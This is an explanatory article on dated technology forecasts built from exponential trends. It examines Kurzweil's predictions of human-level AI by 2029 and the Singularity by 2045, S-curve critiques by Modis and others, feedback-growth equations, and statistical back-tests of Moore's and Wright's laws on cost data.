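# Exponential technology curves as a basis for dated forecasts

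## The claim that technology curves give dates

Some technological forecasters use measured trends to estimate what machines will be able to do, and when. They plot a quantity over several decades, such as the number of calculations a dollar buys, find that it has multiplied by about the same factor in each equal period, and extend the line into the future. The best-known of these forecasters, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that the trends are regular enough to put calendar dates on future capabilities. He predicts human-level artificial intelligence (AI) by 2029 and, by 2045, the "Singularity", his name for a merger of human and machine intelligence that transforms human life.

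Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, starts from a mistake that he finds in most long-range forecasts. Their authors take what he calls the "intuitive linear" view and assume that change will go on at the pace they have lately experienced. A short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight, so experience gives little warning of what is coming. Against this he sets the "historical exponential" view, on which the pace itself keeps rising. By his estimate the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that 25 calendar years bring a century of progress at the rate of 2001. (One gets that figure by counting ten years at twice the old rate, ten at four times and five at eight times.)

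Progress in general has no unit, so nobody can plot it. The dated forecasts depend on narrower, measurable series, above all price-performance, the performance bought per unit of money. Ray Kurzweil said in a radio interview, Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), that he had used a single chart of the price-performance of computation for most of his predictions.

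### Doubling times, straight lines and S-curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period of equal length. The time it takes to double is its doubling time. If the quantity is x today and doubles every T years, it will be x · 2^(t/T) after t years.

Kurzweil often illustrates this with the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA, which was scheduled to take fifteen years. In Fortune's account, the project had finished 1 percent of the work after seven years. At a steady pace, the whole project would have taken seven centuries. But the finished share was doubling every year, and seven more doublings would bring 1 percent to 128 percent, enough to complete the work in the fourteenth year.

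On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as high as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. To get a date, a forecaster picks the level at which they expect some capability to arrive (the threshold), extends the line to that level, and reads off the year. If the current level is x and the doubling time is T years, the line reaches a threshold L in T · log₂(L/x) years.

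The formula's date is much more sensitive to errors in the doubling time than to errors in the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a million times today's level, or about 20 doublings. The quantity reaches it in 20 years if it doubles every year, almost 27 if it doubles every sixteen months, and 40 if it doubles every two years. A tenfold error in the threshold changes the wait by only 3.3 doublings. Kurzweil relies on this when he says that even very wrong estimates of the brain's computing capacity would shift his dates by relatively few years.

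In 2001 he claimed that the price-performance of computing grows double exponentially, meaning that the exponential rate itself rises exponentially. He had plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century on a logarithmic scale, where growth at a constant exponential rate would form a straight line, and found that the trend curved upward. In his data, price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He explains this with a small mathematical model of two feedbacks, in which better computers help engineers design the next ones and cheaper computing attracts more money.

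One objection is that growth runs into limits. Many processes follow an S-curve, which is nearly exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. In the most common S-curve, the logistic, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling reached. A technology at a tenth of its ceiling has therefore lost only a tenth of its initial growth rate, so its record up to then looks much like an exponential.

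Kurzweil accepts that each method follows an S-curve. His claim is about the succession of methods, which he describes in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (2004) as a cascade of S-curves. In the 1950s engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum. By then transistors already had a market in portable radios, and they replaced the tubes. Kurzweil counts five such methods in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He wrote in 2001 that the fifth would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would follow. Under his law of accelerating returns, technology improves exponentially or faster because each stage supplies better tools for the next and new methods replace exhausted ones. This requires each successor to be ready roughly on time.

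It differs from two older regularities, Moore's law and Wright's law. Moore's law, named after the Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, originally meant the regular doubling of components on a chip, and Kurzweil applies it only to the fifth of his methods. Researchers who study forecasting use the name more broadly, for any steady exponential fall in a technology's cost over time. Under Wright's law, named after the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. If that percentage is 20, a product that costs $100 when the factory has made a thousand units costs $80 at two thousand and $64 at four thousand. Wright's law relates cost to production rather than time, so anyone who wants a date from it must also predict how fast production will grow. The two laws give the same dates when production grows exponentially, but different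 dates when demand surges or stalls.

### Beyond computing

The claim is ambitious because Kurzweil applies it to all of technology, and he says it can be measured most precisely in information technologies. In 2001 he wrote that wireless capacity was doubling every 10 to 11 months and that mechanical and electronic parts were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 per linear dimension per decade. The number of internet hosts had quadrupled from 20,000 to 80,000 in two years of the 1980s, but the public noticed the growth only a decade later, when the same quadrupling took the number from 20 million to 80 million. He expected DNA sequencing and the resolution of brain scanners to keep improving similarly. In a lecture summarised under the title *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), he showed some fifteen or more graphs of such trends, including counts of nanotechnology patents, and told the audience that everything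 to do with information technology doubles every 12 to 15 months.

Several forecasts depend on more than one of these curves. Kurzweil's date of about 2030 for "nanobots", robots the size of blood cells that would scan a brain from inside its capillaries, assumes both cheaper computation and smaller machines. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* objects that he picked technologies that fit exponential curves and left out the many that do not. Showing more successful curves does not answer this objection, because it leaves the number of failures unknown.

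### Three links from a curve to a capability in use

A dated forecast based on a technology curve depends on three claims: the measured trend will continue, reaching a given level will produce a given capability, and that capability will become a working product in common use. Kurzweil's best-known prediction, that computing power equal to a brain's will lead to human-level AI, requires all three.

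In his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns", Kurzweil projected that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023, though elsewhere in the essay he has personal computers reaching that level by around 2020. This claim is about price and speed, so it can be checked without any opinion about intelligence.

Moving from that level to a capability is harder. The number comes from anatomy: 100 billion neurons, times 1,000 connections each, times 200 calculations per second in each connection. No machine had shown human abilities at any speed. Kurzweil also cited a suggestion by the roboticist Hans Moravec and others that efficient simulations need about 1,000 times less computation than the simulated neurons could in theory perform, which would bring the threshold ten doublings closer. He called hardware "necessary but not sufficient", since someone must also supply the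 software. He thought the most promising route was to scan the brain and copy its methods, though he also described neural networks that would learn by reading the world's literature.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI timelines, reconstructs the argument of Kurzweil's 2005 book in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). Kurzweil expects the software to be ready when the hardware is because he sees exponential progress in brain research too. He argues that the resolution of brain scanners doubles every year, databases of brain data double about as fast, and working models follow close behind. The group replies that he never measures this progress in years or compares it with the hardware curve, so a reader cannot tell whether the software would come in time. That seems right, though it is a problem for his dates rather than for his general expectation. In Edge's *The Singularity*,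 Kurzweil himself says that brain-level hardware within about twenty years is widely accepted but that the software is "more controversial".

Even after a program matches a person in a laboratory, its use may be delayed because it is too costly, unreliable or legally awkward. In 2001 Kurzweil had a reason to expect a short delay. His team had spent years teaching one computer to recognise speech, and any other computer could then download the result in seconds. But in the 2024 interview with Science Friday, he said that driverless cars have been held up partly because people want no accidents at all. Price-performance charts do not show that kind of delay.

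The links can fail separately. Brain-equivalent hardware might fall to $1,000 on schedule while the software for human-level AI is still missing. Or a company might run human-level AI in a data centre that cost billions, while $1,000 still buys far less than a brain's worth of computing. The capability forecast would then come true even though the reasoning behind it was wrong.

### The main dates, and what has changed

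The table lists Kurzweil's principal forecasts with the kind of claim each one makes.

| Forecast | Date | Where he gives it | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers built into clothing, bodies and surroundings | 2010 | Kurzweil, 2005 lecture | Common use |
| Computers read and understand documents on their own | By the 2010s | Kurzweil, 2001 essay | Capability |
| Transistor shrinking on flat chips ends | By 2019 | Kurzweil, 2001 essay | Trend |
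| $1,000 buys the computing power of one brain | About 2023 | Kurzweil, 2001 essay | Trend |
| AI passes the Turing test | By 2029 | Books of 1999, 2005 and 2024 | Capability |
| Medicine returns a year of life expectancy for each year lived | 2029 to 2035 | Science Friday, 2024 | Capability and use |
| Nanobots scan the brain from inside | About 2030 | Kurzweil, 2001 essay | Capability |
| Solar and wind power supply all energy | About 2034 | Science Friday, 2024 | Common use |
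| The Singularity | About 2045 | Books of 2005 and 2024 | Capability and use |
| $1,000 buys the computing power of all human brains | About 2049 | Kurzweil, 2001 essay | Trend |

In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges converse by text and try to tell a program from a person. The date for the Singularity has a longer derivation. According to AI Impacts, Kurzweil's 2005 book puts the combined capacity of all living human brains at 10²⁶ calculations per second. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, so each year's new machines would match the whole of humanity. Kurzweil does not regard that as profound enough, so he places the Singularity in the mid-2040s, when a year's production would be a billion times greater. AI Impacts asks why a billion should be the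 right multiple, and why the events of the early 2030s would not already be disruptive. Kurzweil answers neither question in the argument as AI Impacts presents it, so the 2045 date depends on a threshold that he chose rather than measured.

Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, keeps both headline dates but changes the shape of the curve they are based on. He now describes the price-performance of computation as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, doubling about every sixteen months. In 2001 he described it as doubling every year, with the rate of doubling still increasing.

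Kurzweil has also changed the threshold. He told Science Friday that it was about a trillion calculations per second and would be reached in 2029. He presumably meant a trillion per dollar, the unit of his chart, which had already reached 135 billion. At sixteen months per doubling, the rest takes a little under four years. A trillion per dollar is 10¹⁵ for $1,000, a twentieth of the 2001 figure. The same trend would reach the 2001 threshold in the early 2030s. The 2001 forecast also had the hardware arriving about six years before the AI, which left some time for the software, while the 2024 version has them arriving at the same time.

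The content of the forecasts has shifted too. Kurzweil says he made a prediction about the Turing test in 1999, and he still holds to it, under strict rules agreed for a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. In the radio interview he recalled the same prediction as covering an AI that can do anything a human can. By 2026, if the podcast summary in Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown* is accurate, he defined the 2029 milestone as expertise in thousands of fields instead of passing the Turing test. That is a harder target than the original. His forecast for the Singularity, however, has become more modest. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as expecting a billionfold gain in effective intelligence by 2045, while the 2024 book gives a gain of many millionfold and the podcast summary a thousandfold.

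### Others who reason this way, and critics

Moravec argued before Kurzweil did that the falling price of computation would lead to machines that match the brain. Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE competitions, fully endorses the method. In *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)*, he praises Kurzweil for predicting when things would happen as well as what would happen, and he treats the dates 2029 and 2045 as still credible.

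Critics dispute different steps in the argument. Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies growth curves, disputes the trend because he expects the overall process to level off as its parts do. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves questioned the step from hardware to capability, arguing that understanding of the brain and of software does not improve exponentially. On longevity, 24 Kanal's *Футуролог говорит, что уже скоро продолжительность жизни будет расти быстрее* reports the objection of epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky, who with colleagues found that gains in life expectancy in the longest-lived countries mostly slowed between 1990 and 2019.

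The economist John Quiggin reviewed Kurzweil's 2005 book when it appeared and later reposted his review. Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, identifies Moore's law as the key to the argument about AI and jokes that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is twenty years away. The implication that the date keeps receding is unfair to Kurzweil. He has given 2029 as his date for human-level AI since 1999, apart from one mention of 2027 in Fortune, and 2045 as his date for the Singularity since 2005. The thresholds and definitions behind those dates have been less stable.

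## Theoretical arguments for lasting exponential growth

Kurzweil gives two reasons to expect exponential trends to last for decades. He argues that better computers help engineers design even better ones, and that new methods replace old ones as the old ones reach their limits. He put the first argument into equations, so readers can check what follows from it.

### Kurzweil's equations

In his 2001 essay Kurzweil uses three quantities: V is the power of computing per unit of cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t is time. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. In symbols, V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V. Substituting the first into the second gives

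dW/dt = c₁c₂W.

Kurzweil's model assumes that computing power, V, is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, W (V = c₁W), and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power (dW/dt = c₂V). Together these assumptions give W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), so both quantities grow exponentially. Kurzweil considers the first assumption cautious because innovations multiply each other's effects. If a better circuit and a better processor design each raise computing power by some factor, using both raises it by the product of the two factors.

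This model has a fixed doubling time, whereas the doubling times in Kurzweil's data got shorter. He therefore adds N, the total spending on computation, which he assumes to grow exponentially, and he lets knowledge grow in proportion to N times V. The solution he prints is

V = Ca · (Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t),

which he calls a double exponential. It is not one. Raising a power to a further power multiplies the exponents, so the expression equals Ca · Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²). Its growth rate rises by the same amount every year, whereas in a double exponential the growth rate rises by the same percentage every year.

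The mistake is in the algebra only. If N = c₃e^(c₄t), his assumptions give dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W. Dividing by W and integrating yields

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)],

which is a true double exponential, with a growth rate of c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t). Kurzweil solves the equation correctly, up to a constant factor, in the appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005).

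Even the correct version assumes its second exponential rather than deriving it. Kurzweil writes that computing attracts more money as it improves, but in his equations spending (N) depends only on time. If N were instead proportional to computing power (V), as his verbal argument suggests, dW/dt would be proportional to W², and knowledge (W) would become infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil rejects this solution in the appendix because finite matter and energy could hardly hold infinite knowledge. If spending stopped growing, the model would reduce to a plain exponential. The theory of accelerating returns therefore gives three different curves, depending on the assumption about spending.

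### How strong the feedback has to be

The assumption that knowledge grows at a rate exactly proportional to its current stock matters just as much. A more general form is dW/dt = kW^r. When r is 1, this is Kurzweil's first model. When r is below 1, doubling the stock of knowledge less than doubles the pace of discovery, and when r is above 1, it more than doubles it. For any r other than 1, if W starts at 1, the solution is W = [1 + (1 − r)kt]^(1/(1 − r)). The table uses k = 0.1 and counts t in years, so all three versions initially grow at 10 percent a year.

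| Year | W if r = 0.9 | W if r = 1 | W if r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 90 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 100 | 1,024 | 22,026 | infinite |

After ten years the highest and lowest values differ by only about a tenth, which the ordinary scatter in technology data would hide. But the forecast date for W reaching 1,000 would be year 50 in one version, year 69 in another and just before year 100 in the third.

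Economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" solution of this equation because r must equal exactly 1. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that this condition looks so narrow partly because economists have assumed that growth depends on a power of W. If the rate of growth is instead proportional to W log W, the result is a double exponential, which never becomes infinite. Kurzweil proposes a similar equation in his appendix. He argues that the value of a network of n users is proportional to n log n, and that a similar effect among ideas would give dW/dt = W + W ln W. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec solves the same equation and contrasts it with powers of W, where any exponent above 1 makes W infinite at some date, though possibly a remote one.

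Kurzweil thus offers two unrelated explanations for the upward bend in the data, growing budgets and network effects. The bend does not show which explanation is right, or whether either is. It also does not clearly favour his curve, a double exponential. An abstract posted as *singularity as phase transition* (2011) describes tests on six long series for data storage, transmission and computing speed, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. The tests rejected plain exponential growth in all six. But a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date, fitted the data better than the double exponential more often than not. No real machine can follow a hyperbola to infinity, so a forecast based on that curve must eventually fail, even where it fits the existing data better.

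The most extreme version of the feedback argument comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers running on the computers they improve. If the first doubling of speed takes them two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord replies that each round of improvement needs some minimum time, since people or machines must design and manufacture each new generation of chips. With any fixed minimum, growth can be faster than exponential but cannot become infinite in a finite time, however much each round adds.

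Kurzweil also never measures knowledge (W) separately from computing power (V), so the equation V = c₁W in effect defines one by the other. Growth that is exponential on one scale might have a different shape on another. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress has been roughly linear in Elo points, the standard rating of players. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength based on the odds of winning, and on that measure the same progress is exponential.

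### When discoveries get harder

In 2011 Allen and Greaves gave a reason to think that r is below 1, at least for the science that Kurzweil hoped would supply the software. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it is "getting harder as we learn more", an effect they call the complexity brake. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, human-level AI needs software, which could be obtained in three ways: by understanding the brain in scientific detail, by duplicating brains, or by building an equivalent from scratch. Allen thinks scientists are unlikely to understand the brain in that detail by 2045 unless science accelerates massively.

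Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, first complains that Allen cites only the 2001 essay and does not answer the arguments of the 2005 book. In a relevant argument in the book's appendix, Kurzweil follows evolutionary psychologists who describe the brain as a collection of modules that evolved step by step, and he treats knowledge of the brain as something researchers accumulate one algorithm at a time. This is a reason to expect steady accumulation, but it does not show that each new piece will be as easy to find as the last, which Allen and Greaves deny. Their argument also has a gap, because companies built the large language models of the 2020s by training networks on text, without a detailed understanding of the brain. Neuroscience could therefore slow down badly without holding up AI by the same amount.

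Economists have a more general version of the brake. Charles Jones proposed in 1995 that

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1 − β),

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. The positive number β expresses how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. With a fixed number of researchers, A cannot keep growing exponentially. As Ord explains, Jones's answer was that the number of researchers has itself grown exponentially.

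Suppose that λ is 1, β is 0.2 and a technology doubles every two years. Each doubling makes further proportional progress about 15 percent harder, so five doublings make it twice as hard. To keep doubling every two years, the industry must double its research staff every ten years. If the staff stops growing, the next five doublings take about 14 years instead of ten, and the five after that take about 29.

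Moore's law is the best-known case of this kind. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in their 2020 paper "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" that the chip industry had needed more and more researchers to keep up the same pace of doubling. Ord adds that it has also needed growing amounts of capital.

Kurzweil added growing budgets to his model to explain why doubling times get shorter. If ideas also get harder to find, exponentially growing budgets would only keep the doubling time constant. Suppose that dW/dt is proportional to N·W^(1 − β), and that spending, N, grows at a constant rate g. In the long run W then grows exponentially at the rate g/β. The roughly straight line in Kurzweil's 2024 book fits this account, although other accounts would produce it as well. The role of spending matters a great deal to a forecaster, because spending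 on computing cannot outgrow the rest of the economy forever, and progress would slow soon after spending did.

Another explanation of Moore's law is that chipmakers made it come true. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil quotes Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who called the law "a set of industry expectations and goals". Such a goal can make progress more regular. If the firms that make chips, factory equipment and software all plan for the same date, each has a reason to be ready by then and little reason to be ready earlier. Kurzweil objects that exponential growth in computing started with the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 census, long before a chip industry existed to set goals. This is a good objection to Isaac's view as an account of the whole century, but it leaves open how much of the regularity since the 1960s came from planning. Moore changed the doubling interval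 from one year in 1965 to two years in 1975, which is easier to understand if the law was partly a plan. Where planning is responsible, the trend depends on firms continuing to think the goal is worth the cost, and forecasters should not expect the same regularity in fields where nobody coordinates.

### Whether S-curves add up to an exponential

Kurzweil also argues, without relying on a feedback equation, that the sequence of methods continues after each individual method levels off. Critics often compare technology to rabbits in Australia, which multiplied exponentially until food and space ran short. Kurzweil answers that the resources behind the sequence are "relatively unbounded" because each stage supplies better tools, and human ingenuity and changing markets keep offering new directions. He expects the physical limits of matter and energy to become an issue only within a couple of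 centuries. When the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether he had chosen data points to suit his curves, Kurzweil replied that adding more machines makes the pattern clearer, with one S-curve for each method.

A sequence of S-curves produces exponential growth only if the average growth rate stays about the same from one curve to the next. If each new method raises performance a hundredfold and lasts ten years, performance rises a hundredfold per decade indefinitely. If the second method instead lasts twenty years and the third forty, with the same hundredfold gains, the average growth rate halves each time. The growth rate also falls if the methods arrive on time but bring smaller gains. Kurzweil can point to four successful changes of method in computing, which support the idea that a fifth will come but do not establish when, or how much it will raise performance.

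Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that a sequence of S-curves normally has a limit of its own, because the small curves lie inside a larger "envelope" S-curve that also levels off. He cites the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which took three centuries and came in four phases, and the spread of Italian railways, which came in three waves. In his model, the small curves last longest around the middle of the large one and get shorter towards both ends. Kurzweil sees increasingly rapid changes of method as a sign of acceleration, but to Modis, product generations that have started to get shorter suggest that the technology is past its midpoint. If they have shrunk to about a third of their longest duration, he would call the technology 87 percent exhausted.

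Early data cannot settle the dispute. The next table compares an exponential with two logistic S-curves. All three start at 1 and initially double in about one period.

| Periods elapsed | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 10,000 | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 7 | 128 | 126 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

After five periods the values have grown about thirtyfold and are still within 3 percent of each other. Yet the exponential reaches a threshold of 5,000 after 12.3 periods, the middle curve reaches it after 13.3, and the last curve never reaches it. Modis calculates that the exponential is 15 percent above the S-curve only when the S-curve has reached 13 percent of its ceiling. He also gives a real example, total US oil production, which an exponential fitted about as well as an S-curve from 1859 to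 1951.

A forecaster who therefore prefers the S-curve must still estimate its ceiling, and the early data are no more useful for that. Modis reports a statistical uncertainty of up to 75 percent either way for a ceiling estimated from the beginning of a curve, but the choice of period can matter far more. The S-curve he fits to population data for 1900 to 2009 flattens on a chart that goes up only to 10 billion people, while the one he fits to data for the past two thousand years has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion. For transistors per chip, he required the curve to reach a ceiling by the late 2020s instead of estimating the ceiling from the data.

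Modis also maintains that a process below about a tenth of its ceiling cannot have a serious impact on society. If so, any trend now changing the world can grow at most about tenfold from here. His own example is evidence against this claim. He puts the chips of 2012 at 12.5 percent of their ceiling and says that transistor counts had doubled every two years since the early 1970s. By these figures, chips in 1992 were at roughly 0.01 percent of the ceiling, and personal computers were already common in offices by then.

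Modis and Kurzweil are closer on the general principle than this dispute suggests. Modis notes that Kurzweil also expects exponential trends to level off eventually, but only after the Singularity. Ord likewise describes exponential growth as a good model for the start of many processes that later reach a plateau. A dated forecast depends on whether the ceiling is above or below its threshold, and judging that takes knowledge of the particular technology. Kurzweil had such knowledge when he wrote that transistors on flat chips would stop shrinking by 2019, because their features would by then be only a few atoms wide. He had no comparable knowledge about the sequence of methods as a whole.

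Modis has tried to test the exponential against the S-curve using a list of 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the internet. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he observes that an exponential would have brought new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018. He sees none, while his S-curve puts the next around 2033. This is weak evidence, because what counts as a milestone is a matter of judgment. He suggests that the 2033 milestone may be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, but a reader who already counts the past decade's AI as a milestone would get a different result. In his 2012 chapter, he also concedes that milestones may seem to crowd together merely because people remember recent events better.

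### Where the rates and dates come from

None of these arguments contains a rate of growth. The constants in Kurzweil's equations could take any positive value, and he does not work them out from anything known about engineers or budgets. For his dates he uses a separate formula, fitted to the calculators and computers of the twentieth century:

log₁₀(calculations per second for $1,000) = 6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00.

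The fitted formula gives the computing power of one brain for $1,000 in about 2024 and that of all human brains in 2049, both within a year of the dates in his essay. Because the dates come from this fit, the slip in his algebra hardly affects them. If a curve with the mistaken t² in the exponent is drawn through the formula's values for 1900 and 2000, it reaches the same two levels in about 2022 and 2047. The dates depend much more on whether the growth rate keeps rising. If it had stayed at the formula's value for 2000, they would be about 2028 and 2068.

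A theory of acceleration can give a reason to expect a trend to last, but the forecast date depends on the data series used to set the pace. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the rate at which coal extraction doubled, and later extended it to human thought. By 1909 he was predicting that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

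## Back-tests of trend forecasts across many technologies

Forecasters cannot derive a growth rate from theory, so they have to estimate one from past data and assume it will hold. Researchers can test that assumption without waiting decades by running a back-test, or hindcast. They pick a past year, extend the trend using only the data up to that year, and compare the forecast with what happened afterwards. They can repeat this from every possible starting year and for dozens of technologies to measure how large the errors usually are and how quickly they grow as the forecast reaches further ahead.

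Most of these tests use the cost of a unit, such as a watt of solar capacity or a bit of computer memory. They therefore address only one of the three claims behind a dated forecast, that the measured trend will continue.

### Six rules for falling costs

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six rules for predicting the costs of 62 technologies. Their database, at the Santa Fe Institute, covers chemicals, computer hardware, energy and a few other products such as beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each technology. They measured progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit. They included a data series only if the unit had kept the same function and the yearly cost and production figures had no gaps.

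| Rule | What determines the cost |
|---|---|
| Moore's law | Time |
| Wright's law | Cumulative production |
| Wright's law with a lag | Cumulative production one year earlier |
| Goddard's law | Production in the current year |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's rule | Cumulative production and current production |
| Nordhaus's rule | Time and cumulative production |

For each technology and starting year, the back-test fitted every rule to the earlier data and measured the error as the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual costs. On this scale, predicting twice the true cost is as large an error as predicting half of it.

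A back-test is better evidence than a close fit, as Nordhaus's rule shows. The rule fit past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. It splits the fall in cost between time and cumulative production, which usually rise together, so the split depends on small chance variations in the data.

The other five rules performed similarly. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law did almost as well, though it was somewhat weaker at long horizons. For all five, the square root of the logarithmic error grew by roughly 0.025 for each additional year. The choice of technology affected forecast error about ten times as much as the choice of rule. Costs were easiest to forecast for products whose costs change slowly, such as beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium.

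### Why Moore's and Wright's laws nearly tie

The near tie surprised Nagy and colleagues because the two laws have such different economic meanings, with costs depending on time in one and on production in the other. The explanation comes from a 1979 paper by Devendra Sahal. Suppose that cost falls exponentially at a rate a and cumulative production, Q, grows exponentially at a rate r:

cost = C₀e^(−at) and Q = Q₀e^(rt).

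Solving the second equation for t and substituting it into the first gives

cost = C₀(Q/Q₀)^(−a/r),

which is Wright's law with an exponent of −a/r. If production grows steadily, the same data will fit both laws.

For solar modules, for example, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimate in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that the logarithm of the price fell by 0.121 a year while that of cumulative production rose by 0.318. Sahal's formula then gives an exponent of −0.38, as does a direct estimate from prices and production. With that exponent, each doubling of cumulative production lowered the price by about 23 percent.

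Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost all of their 62 series. The good record of Moore's law therefore comes from a period of steadily expanding production, and it does not show that costs would keep falling on schedule if the expansion stopped. They point out that their database has too few examples of production that did not grow exponentially to separate Moore's law from Wright's law. This gap is serious for computing, because growth in spending must eventually slow.

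Lafond and colleagues back-tested Wright's law and Moore's law on 51 technologies. They based the Wright's law forecasts on actual future production, which a real forecaster would not know, but these forecasts were still only slightly better than those from Moore's law. Forecasts from the two laws usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

Their mathematics explains why the extra information helped so little. To learn how cost responds to production, a forecaster needs years in which cumulative production grew unusually fast or slowly. But one year's output is a small part of cumulative production, so swings in output barely change the total. If output grows by about 10 percent a year, cumulative production is less than a quarter as volatile as output, so it rises almost steadily with time.

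If production causes costs to fall, Wright's law is more useful for deciding how many solar panels a government should subsidise than for setting dates. The evidence that production has this effect is mixed. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Alberth in which Wright's law did far better than a time trend. They also cite a 2016 study by Magee and colleagues, which found that costs kept falling exponentially even where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

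### Costs as a random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how wrong a trend forecast is likely to be. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. A falling cost has a negative drift.

Nagy and colleagues had instead fitted a straight line through all the past data. If a shortage pushes a price 20 percent above its trend, the price should soon return to the line under their method, while under the random walk the increase is permanent and every later forecast starts from the higher level. For a product whose price falls by 10 percent a year, that delays every forecast date by almost two years. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially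 over short periods.

The back-test started with 66 cost series and kept the 53 that showed statistically significant improvement. Each forecast used only the latest six years of data, which give five yearly changes. The estimated drift is the average of those changes, so it depends only on the first and last values. Forecasting every later year in the series from every possible starting year produced 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less.

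The errors come from two sources. Future shocks accumulate, which adds K² to the expected squared error for each year ahead. The forecaster also has only an estimate of the drift, and a mistake in the slope of a line matters more the further the line extends. With m yearly changes in the sample and a horizon of τ years, the expected squared error is

K²(τ + τ²/m).

The table gives the part in brackets for samples of different lengths.

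| Years ahead | 6 years of data (m = 5) | 17 years of data (m = 16) | 34 years of data (m = 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 30 | 16 | 13 |
| 20 | 100 | 45 | 32 |

With six years of data, two-thirds of the expected squared error at ten years comes from the uncertain drift. With 34 years of data, less than a quarter does. The two sources contribute equally when the forecast reaches as far into the future as the sample of changes reaches into the past. (There is a further correction because K is also an estimate, but it matters only in small samples.)

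In the back-tests the errors grew with the horizon in the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. Farmer and Lafond's remedy was to let part of each year's shock carry over into the next. A parameter θ measures how much carries over, and it changes the expected squared error to K²A*/(1 + θ²), where

A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m).

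With θ at 0.63, the formula matched the errors well at nearly all horizons up to 20 years. That value was chosen to produce the match, though, and averaging the estimates from individual series gave only 0.25, which was too low to explain the errors. The agreement in overall size is therefore partly a result of how θ was chosen. The match is still informative because one value worked for so many horizons and also gave roughly the right proportions of large and small errors.

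Longer samples also gave better forecasts, at least up to the 17 years of data that Farmer and Lafond examined in most detail. This is probably the best evidence for extrapolating technology trends, because if rates of improvement changed often, including old data would make forecasts worse.

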